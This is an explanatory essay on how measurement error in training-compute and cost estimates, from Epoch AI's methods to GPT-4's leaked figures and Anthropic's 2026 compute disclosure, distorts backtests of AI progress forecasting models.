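# Uncertain ground truth in the data used to check AI progress models

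## What a backtest compares, and how the recorded outcome can be wrong

A quantitative model of AI progress is a set of equations, or a computer simulation, that uses past data to produce numerical forecasts. The word "model" can also mean a trained system such as GPT-4, so we call the first a *forecasting model* and the second an *AI model*.

Most forecasting models predict one or more of five things. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Cost is the money spent on training or running an AI model. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test problems that an AI model solves. A time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons. Research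 speed is how much faster AI development goes when AI does part of the work.

These quantities feed into one another. The simulation in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for expected changes in compute and labour and for AI's own contribution to research. It then gives a date by which AI could do all of a leading company's coding. Such dates are sensitive to the model's inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, an earlier forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the same equations with newer data give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

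A *backtest* compares a forecasting model's output with the values on record for a past period. One way to run it is to hide the later data from the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 AI models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted six forecasting models to the oldest group and predicted the next group's benchmark scores, then fitted them to the two oldest groups and predicted the third group's scores, and so on. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The best of the six had an error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight percentage points.

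The other way is to publish a forecast and wait for the outcome. The same team predicted that by January 2026 the best AI models would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, with the best available tools, and 54% with a simple standard set-up. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best actual scores were 74.5% in mid-2025 and 81% at the end of the year. Across all the quantitative measures it graded, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

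### Three numbers, of which two are visible

It is natural to read 85 against 74.5 as a forecast that was ten and a half points too high. That reading takes the 74.5 for granted. Behind every such comparison stand three numbers: the prediction, the *recorded value* (the figure the backtest treats as what happened, whether someone measured it or estimated it) and the *true value* that the record is meant to capture. Nobody sees the true value. What a backtest reports is a sum:

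recorded − predicted = (true − predicted) + (recorded − true)

The first bracket is forecast error and the second is measurement error. If the two are independent and the measurement error averages zero, their mean squares add. If the recorded scores in a backtest are typically off by five points, a perfect forecasting model would still show an error of five points, and a model that shows an error of 8.2 points would have a forecast error of about 6.5.

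Weather forecasters face the same problem because rain gauges and radar also make errors. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) builds on earlier work by the statistician Christopher Ferro, who showed that noise in the data used to check forecasts can make the worse of two forecasts rank higher. Noise can therefore change the ranking of forecasting models as well as the size of their measured errors.

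In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public data behind AI forecasts, Costa (2026) writes each benchmark score as a function of the AI model's underlying ability, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget during the test, the scoring procedure and the date, plus an error term. Most forecasts are about only the ability, but a change in any of the others can move the score even when the AI model does not change.

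### Four kinds of error

*Random error* varies independently between data points, and its effect shrinks when many points are averaged. Errors in estimates of training compute are an example. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expected most of their estimates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to be correct within a factor of about two, and treated overestimates and underestimates as equally likely.

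*Shared error* affects many data points at once, and averaging does not remove it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to filling in its database of AI models, puts typical chip utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50% of peak speed. When developers do not report utilisation, estimators have to assume a figure, and one that is too high for a whole generation of chips raises every estimate based on it. Shared error can also come from testing. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme, and Costa warns that common tasks and methods can make their errors correlated.

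A *mismatch of definition* arises when the prediction and the record refer to different things. Sevilla and colleagues count only the compute used in the final training run, because papers seldom report the trial runs before it. A correct forecast of all the compute used to develop an AI model would therefore look too high compared with their figures.

*Later revision* changes the record. A *data vintage* is the version of a dataset available at a given date, and a forecast fitted to one vintage may be checked against another. For example, when METR replaced its first set of time-horizon measurements with version 1.1, the AI Futures Project had to adjust for the change before comparing the new values with its April 2025 forecast.

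Real cases rarely keep these apart, and every one of those treated below shows at least one of the four.

### A prediction of 10^26 and a record of 3 × 10^25

Compute figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A factor of ten is one *order of magnitude*. On a logarithmic scale, each order of magnitude takes up the same distance, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the training compute of leading AI models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. That is 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

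Errors in compute estimates are also multiplicative, so estimators describe them as factors, such as "a factor of three", rather than fixed amounts. They usually give a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that should capture the true value in a given share of cases. Epoch AI labels its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 either way. It labels GPT-4 "speculative".

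Suppose a forecasting model predicts that the largest AI model of some year will use 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the recorded value is 3 × 10^25. The forecast is more than three times the recorded value. If the record could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true value could lie anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The prediction falls within that range, so the mismatch does not refute the forecast.

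It hardly supports the forecast either, because a true value of 3 × 10^24 is also within the band and would make the prediction 33 times too high. The band covers two orders of magnitude, or roughly three years of growth at the historical rate, so a single record of this quality cannot distinguish a forecasting model that is on time from one that is a year early. Whether the prediction counts as a miss depends as much on the width of the band as on its distance from the recorded value. If the same entry had carried a threefold band, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25, the prediction would have fallen just outside it.

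More data may help, depending on whether the errors are shared. Suppose the recorded values for twenty AI models are each uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and on average they fall a factor of three below the predictions. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the uncertainty by the square root of twenty on a log scale, leaving a factor of about 1.7 either way, and a threefold average miss is strong evidence against the forecasting model. If the errors all come from one doubtful assumption shared by the twenty values, the average is still uncertain by a factor of ten, so twenty records are no more informative than one. Most real datasets fall somewhere between these cases.

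### Error in the outcome, error in the input

So far, the uncertain figure has been the outcome that a model tries to predict. Forecasting models also take uncertain figures as inputs, where the same error causes a different kind of problem.

When a line is fitted to training compute over time, the release dates are known almost exactly, but the compute figures are uncertain. Random errors in compute scatter the points around the line, which makes the growth rate less certain but on average doesn't change the slope. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for this by refitting their line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. For ordinary AI models released between 2010 and 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 9.0. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the line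 would shift up or down, but its slope and the doubling time would stay the same. A shared error that grew over the years would change both.

Now put compute on the horizontal axis and a benchmark score on the vertical, as a forecasting model does when it predicts ability from compute. Errors now move points sideways. The points furthest to the right are disproportionately those whose compute someone overestimated, and their scores are too low for the place where they stand. On the far left the opposite happens. The fitted line comes out too flat. Statisticians call this *attenuation* or regression dilution, and its expected size in a simple straight-line fit with many data points is

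expected fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

where var(x) is the variance, or squared spread, of the true input values and var(error) the variance of the errors in them. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, a guide for medical researchers, calls the fraction the reliability ratio. It lies between 0 and 1, and more data of the same quality will not raise it.

How much this matters depends on how widely the true values are spread. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which estimates how much computing power contributes to progress in image recognition, acknowledges that approximate compute figures may have flattened its results. It also argues that small errors have little effect when compute varies over many orders of magnitude, and its own data spanned more than four. The formula supports this argument to a limited extent. The table shows what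 share of the true slope remains, assuming compute values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and normally distributed errors on that scale.

| 90% band on each compute value | Compute spans four orders of magnitude | Compute spans one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 94% | 50% |
| Factor of 10 | 78% | 18% |
| Factor of 31 | 62% | 9% |

The right-hand column is worrying because compute at the frontier grows by one order of magnitude in about a year and a half. A forecasting model fitted only to the leading AI models of a short period therefore covers a range of compute that is small relative to the errors, and those AI models are often the ones whose compute is least certain. If each tenfold increase in compute really adds ten points to a score and the fitted slope is 78% of the true one, extending the line by two more orders of magnitude predicts a gain of about 16 points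 instead of 20. A backtest would then show that the forecasting model was too cautious, even though the only error was in its compute data.

The formula holds only if the errors are unrelated to both the true compute and the score. Otherwise, as *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains, the estimated slope can be too steep or too shallow. For example, when a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes uses an AI model's benchmark scores to estimate the compute it probably needed. In a study of how compute affects benchmark scores, such a point will lie close to the expected curve because its compute was inferred from the scores. Epoch AI tells users to leave these entries out of such studies. The slope is distorted little if an estimator instead gives every AI model in some class the same typical value, because the true values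 then scatter around the recorded one, rather than the recorded values around the true one.

Many forecasters avoid the problem by not using compute, often because they have no estimates of it. Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of 27 selected closed AI models, those whose developers do not release the trained system. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates for this reason. In their backtest, dates also did better than compute in two of three pairings, reducing the error from 0.105 to 0.082 and from 0.197 to 0.095. Compute did slightly better in the third. Part of the explanation may be that exact dates cannot cause attenuation. Pimpale and colleagues suggest instead that release dates also reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Their error figures do not separate the two effects.

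## Training compute of GPT-4 and Claude, estimated from outside

Most developers of leading AI models keep their training compute secret, so forecasters rely largely on outsiders' estimates. The main public collection is Epoch AI's database, which forecasters use both as a source of inputs and to check their predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review, also uses this database and notes that it is a manual selection and not a census. Publications that agree about a model's compute are therefore often repeating the same estimate.

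If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure. If not, there are three ways to fill the gap.

### Chips, operations and scores

One way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Delays in memory and networks keep utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, well below 100%. Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image-generating AI model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. It reported neither the utilisation nor the number format, which is how many bits the chip spends on each number. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, at which a V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

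2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A utilisation of 50% would have given 1.35 × 10^22. The number format can affect the estimate more than utilisation does. For MedBERT, a medical AI model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100, missing details about the format leave the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

The second way is to count the operations. An AI model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. Hence

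training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Compute estimates count a token each time the model trains on it. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's training compute figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The formula is approximate. For the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI also counted operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the formula to all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, because it includes arithmetic for a large table of parameters that the computer only looks up. An error of that size is small by the standards of this field, and Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method, which usually requires a guess about utilisation. But counting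 requires knowing the number of parameters and training tokens, and developers of closed AI models seldom publish either.

The remaining evidence is the benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using AI models with known training compute. For a model with unknown compute, it uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, then takes the median over all benchmarks.

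Epoch AI tested this method on AI models whose compute it knew, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven listed estimates were too high. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP but actually used 1.0 × 10^24. Overestimates are expected, because an AI model with better training algorithms scores higher than its compute would suggest, and the method attributes the difference to extra compute. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to AI models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because it expected the result to be too high.

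The same flaw is another reason for Epoch AI's rule that studies of compute and scores should leave out such estimates. Suppose an AI model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, but better algorithms give it the scores of a typical AI model trained with 4 × 10^25. The database will show 4 × 10^25, which hides the effect of the better algorithms. With enough such points, researchers would conclude that compute predicts scores almost perfectly and that algorithms have not improved. Backtesting a model that predicts scores from compute would be circular in the same way. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each entry, so users can filter out these estimates.

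### GPT-4, input by input

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. The usual estimate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from applying the hardware method to mostly leaked inputs. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of leaked details, gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, 90 to 100 days of training, a utilisation of 32 to 36%, and a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia itself states the remaining input, the chip's peak speed, as 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits.

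At peak speed, 25,000 chips perform 7.8 × 10^18 operations a second, or 6.4 × 10^25 operations over 95 days (8.2 million seconds). At 34% utilisation, the total is 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Using the low ends of the ranges for training time and utilisation gives 1.9 × 10^25, and using the high ends gives 2.4 × 10^25.

If the leak is right, the estimate is good to about 12% either way. Epoch AI nevertheless labels GPT-4 "speculative", which allows for a factor of 31. The wider range reflects doubt about the leak itself. A plausible total doesn't settle that doubt, since quite different inputs can produce it. For example, 10,000 chips running for six months at 40% utilisation would come to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

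Taken literally, though, the band is hard to believe. It runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom would put GPT-4 level with the smallest Llama 3 model, and the top would put it above xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. In a separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI labels the same GPT-4 figure "low-precision" and reserves "speculative" for weaker entries. The three standard bands are coarse, and each label reflects the most uncertain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can overstate the uncertainty about compute.

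Any error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute carries over to other estimates based on it. The start-up Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounded up to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor reportedly trained with 10^25. In its note on Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI mentions that the model's compute was similar to GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site at 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 took three times the recorded compute, the site could do about eight. Estimates of GPT-4's training cost are based on the same number of chips and days of training as the compute estimate.

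Better hardware evidence can change an estimate substantially. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an estimate derived from scores. Epoch AI later assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days for a training run that is apparently GPT-4.5's, based partly on satellite images of the data centre. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits. The low ends of both ranges give 9 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation, and middling values give about 2.6 × 10^26 at 40%, four times the earlier figure. Estimates from scores can evidently be too low as well as too high.

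### From factors to years

For a forecaster, an error in compute is also an error in time. If the compute of leading AI models grows by a fixed factor each year, then

years = log(width of the band) / log(growth per year)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The table shows the result at that rate and at half that rate.

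| Label | Typical reason for it | 90% band, either way | Years at 5x a year | Years at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Developer reports the figure, or only utilisation is missing | Factor of 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Likely | Another important detail, such as number format, is missing | Factor of 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Speculative | Chips and training time are themselves guesses | Factor of 31 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

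Growth of four or six instead of five makes little difference: the 1.4 years for a "likely" entry become 1.7 or 1.3.

The last column is there because fivefold a year is an average since 2020, and recent growth may have been much slower. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth, the record would have risen about thirteenfold by September 2026, but the largest known run was Grok 4, which was less than a tenth larger than Grok 3. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. After GPT-5, Epoch AI acknowledged that scaling had slowed but thought it would probably return to the trend, though perhaps not for long.

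Chip sales provide a check that doesn't depend on what developers disclose about their AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training run can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, by using a larger share of the chips or lasting longer, but not indefinitely. None of this proves that frontier runs have stopped growing at the old rate, because developers may have trained much larger AI models without saying so, and "largest known" covers only the AI models whose training compute someone could estimate.

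### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released some of the information that outsiders had been trying to estimate. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a curve of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts that text. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model learns from feedback on its own attempts at tasks.

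Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the statement about compute on the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used markedly less. Anthropic clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The limit of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while Kaplan's loss curve covers only pretraining.

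McCandlish said "most" rather than "all" and did not give a figure for each AI model. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the size of AI models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less than 10^26, and that Opus 5.0 possibly did too. The statement does not cover AI models that Anthropic has not released.

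The estimates also depend on what counts as a model's training compute. A developer can use a large AI model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5 in this or a similar way. If so, whether Opus 4.8's total exceeds 10^26 could depend on whether Mythos 5's compute is included.

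Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 estimates the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.0 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range for Opus 4 from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI based the 3.7 Sonnet estimate on what Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick in a note reproduced by Willison (2025). Anthropic said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though future ones would be much bigger. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 from the cost and recorded a value near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

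All three of these AI models came out in 2025, so the disclosure doesn't contradict any of the figures, but it does contradict the obvious extrapolation from them. One year of fivefold growth would raise the Sonnet 4 figure to 2.5 × 10^26 and the Opus 4 figure to 7.5 × 10^26. Even the lower number is at least two and a half times too high for most of the 2026 releases.

Nesov had published a guess for the Opus 4 series and revised it within a day. The old guess was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, from about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The new one has about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. The counting formula shows what that does:

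old: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) = 3.0 × 10^26
new: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) = 7.3 × 10^25

To bring the total under the ceiling, Nesov also halved the assumed cluster to the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, switched the number format from 8 bits to 16, and lowered the utilisation. Other combinations would have met the ceiling just as well, so it gives little evidence about which of the assumptions was wrong.

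A factor-of-four correction is tolerable in this kind of work. It would fall well within Epoch AI's "likely" band, and it equals about ten months of progress at fivefold annual growth in compute. It is more troubling if the same correction applies to a whole family of AI models. Forecasting models that divide progress between more compute and better algorithms would then overestimate the contribution of compute and underestimate that of algorithms. If an AI model reached its known abilities with a quarter of the compute that a forecaster had assumed, its algorithms must have been four times as efficient as the forecaster thought. McCandlish similarly attributed much of the recent gain to algorithms, according to IT之家.

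The correction may not apply to OpenAI, Google or xAI. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but concedes that Anthropic can't see their data. If that belief is right, outsiders may overestimate the competitors' training compute by less than they overestimate Claude's, or not at all.

### Counting AI models above 10^26 FLOP

Some regulations apply only to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, used 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

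The forecasting model first projects the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of that compute to training released AI models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It gives the largest training run between 5 and 50% of the training compute and divides the total among AI models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The intervals come from running the simulation a thousand times with different random inputs.

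Kumar and Manning also ran a backtest, and all twelve recorded counts for 2020 to 2023 fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it looks. In four of the twelve cases, the recorded count was zero and the interval ran from zero to zero. The data used for fitting also included the test years. And the recorded counts are based on Epoch AI's estimates, so any error common to those estimates affected both the intervals and the counts and cancelled out.

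Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24. This agreement is weak confirmation because both teams extrapolate from the same database. In Epoch AI's backtest, forecasts of the number of new AI models in 2024 were off by five on average with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019.

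Kumar and Manning start from sums of Epoch AI's compute estimates, so an error common to those estimates carries through to their forecast counts. If every estimate is three times too high, the AI models that really exceed 10^26 are those that the forecast places above 3 × 10^26. Interpolating between the median counts for 10^26 and 10^27 gives a rough estimate of how many such models there would be.

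| End of year | Median forecast above 10^26 (90% interval) | Count if all compute is 3 times too high | Count if 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 7 | 2 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 22 | 10 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 48 | 27 |

If the recorded compute figures share a threefold error, the counts for 2026 and 2027 fall outside their intervals, but the count for 2028 stays just inside. The 2028 count is less sensitive to this error because the forecast puts the largest AI models so far beyond 10^26 by then that moving the threshold by a factor of three changes fewer cases. The intervals reflect uncertainty about growth and about how developers divide their compute, but not errors in the recorded figures.

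Anthropic's disclosure concerns one developer, so its direct effect is smaller than it appears from the table. Suppose someone keeping count in 2026 had followed the trend and entered six Claude models as above 10^26. Removing them would lower a count of 24 to 18, still well within the interval. The forecast would fail only if compute had been similarly overestimated for several large developers. A single entry mattered much more in the early data, because only two models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had a numerical estimate above 10^26. These were Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the range for Claude Opus 4 extended well below that threshold.

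The number of models also depends on the counting rule. Epoch AI counts distinct training runs, so it counts the Chinese AI models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because R1 is V3 with further training. Nesov thinks that Fable 5.2 is likewise Fable 5.0 with more training. A regulator who counts every product on the market would get a higher number.

Even the present count is uncertain. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 AI models above 10^25 FLOP and named 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. The true count could have been from 33 to 55, or slightly outside that range if some of the 33 were below the threshold. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year was 32 to 64, so a count this uncertain could hardly have shown it to be wrong.

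Random errors that would cancel in an average inflate the count of AI models above a high threshold, because more models lie just below the threshold than above it, and so more cross it upwards by mistake. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 are 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and 24 above 10^26. If errors put one in five of each group on the wrong side of 10^26, about 11 move up and 5 move down, and the recorded count is 30 instead of 24. Lowering the threshold brings in models that the higher one missed, but the effect remains. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, where Kumar and Manning's median for the end of the year is 77 models.

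### Whether the growth trend survives

There is a good argument that these errors do not undermine the claim that training compute grows about fivefold a year. Six years of fivefold growth multiply compute by more than 15,000, far more than any of the errors above. Neither random errors nor overestimating every model by the same factor would bias the estimated growth rate. The GPT-4.5 estimate was also apparently too low by a factor of four, which suggests that outsiders do not always overestimate.

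The argument fails if the overestimates grow over time, which they might. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers have published fewer training details in recent years, so later entries rely more on assumptions. Estimates from benchmark scores also drift upwards as algorithms improve, unless someone keeps refitting the curves to newer AI models with known compute. The trend itself also influences the data. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI reasoned that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up Sonnet 3.5 and that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This is a sensible way to guess, but the estimate can't be used as evidence of continued growth because it assumes that growth.

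If estimates drift from accurate at the start of a period to too high by some factor at the end, the true yearly growth is the recorded yearly growth divided by the nth root of that factor, where n is the number of years. The next table assumes recorded growth of fivefold a year.

| Overestimate at the end of the period | True growth per year, over 15 years | Over 6 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
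| Factor of 3 | 4.6x | 4.2x | 2.9x |
| Factor of 10 | 4.3x | 3.4x | 1.6x |
| Factor of 31 | 4.0x | 2.8x | 0.9x |

Over fifteen years, the trend holds under almost any drift. Over six, a tenfold drift would put annual growth below Epoch AI's four-to-sixfold interval, though compute would still double about every seven months. Over two years, drift can hide the trend, and the bottom right-hand figure would mean that compute had shrunk. Nesov's correction for the Opus 4 series was a factor of four. If every leading developer's figures had drifted that far since 2024, true growth over the two years would have been 2.5-fold a year, about the same as the growth in chip sales.

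Recorded training compute rose 22-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, or almost exactly fivefold a year. If GPT-4 took three times the recorded compute, growth was 2.8-fold a year, and if it took a third, 8.9-fold. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, and extending the period to that date gives growth of 2.5-fold a year with the recorded values. A forecasting model that predicted fivefold annual growth after GPT-4 therefore looks very accurate through February 2025 but much too high through September 2026. The lower growth rate over the longer period could reflect a real slowdown or larger runs that nobody outside the companies knows about.

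## Cost figures that depend on definition and are later revised

Cost estimates are based on compute estimates, so any uncertainty about compute also affects cost. Even if we knew exactly how many chips OpenAI used for GPT-4, and for how long, we would still have to choose a price per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) and decide which other expenses to count. Those choices can change the GPT-4 estimate by a factor of twenty.

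### GPT-4 at $40 million, $78 million and $800 million

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the purchase price of GPT-4's chips, servers and network at $800 million. OpenAI could go on using that hardware afterwards, so they charge the training run only for the value that the hardware lost while the run lasted. This is the *amortised* cost. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out, which gives

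amortised cost ≈ value of hardware at the start × 0.32 × training time in years

where 0.32 is the continuous rate that corresponds to 28% a year. The leaked training time of about 95 days roughly reproduces their result. If training began two years after the chip's release, the $800 million of hardware was by then worth $420 million. It lost about 8.4% of that during the run, or $35 million, and electricity brings the total close to their figure of $40 million.

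A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the cloud rental price per chip-hour. Stanford's 2024 AI Index used this method to estimate a cost of $78 million for GPT-4. If 25,000 chips ran for 95 days, or 57 million chip-hours, the estimate implies a price of about $1.37 an hour. Epoch AI worked on both sets of estimates, so the gap between $40 million and $78 million mostly reflects a choice of definition. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices were about twice as high as amortised costs on average. They think rental prices overstate what leading developers pay, because most own their hardware or have private deals.

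Both figures cover only the final training run. They estimate that experiments, failed attempts, testing and fine-tuning bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They put the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. In the four models they studied in this detail, hardware made up 47 to 64% of the full cost and research staff, including their equity, 29 to 49%. If hardware's share of GPT-4's cost was between 47 and 64%, its development cost $140 million to $190 million in total, excluding data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data.

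The other well-known figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked him whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and he said it had cost more. He didn't say which costs he was including. His answer is consistent with the full development cost, and it would contradict the $78 million figure only if he meant the rental value of the final run.

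Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of leading AI models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and predicted that the most expensive model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The table applies this growth rate to each cost figure for GPT-4, starting from its release in March 2023.

| Figure for GPT-4 | What it counts | Trend reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy, final run | November 2026 |
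| $78 million | Cloud rental price, final run | February 2026 |
| $90 million | Amortised hardware, whole development | December 2025 |
| More than $100 million | Not stated (Altman) | Before November 2025 |
| $140–190 million | Hardware, energy and staff, whole development | First half of 2025 |
| $800 million | Purchase of the hardware | June 2023 |

A backtest that compared a forecast of amortised cost with a record of purchase prices would therefore show an error of about three and a half years, even if the forecast were perfect. Remarks by executives are especially hard to use as outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. That figure is five times the trend value for amortised cost at the end of 2024, but about a quarter of the trend value for the price of a cluster.

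### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually exact cost in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, a stage that lengthened the texts the AI model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, and

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek assumed the $2 as a typical rental price, although it trained on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The result is the rental value of the final run, like the AI Index's figure for GPT-4, and nobody paid that sum. DeepSeek said its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

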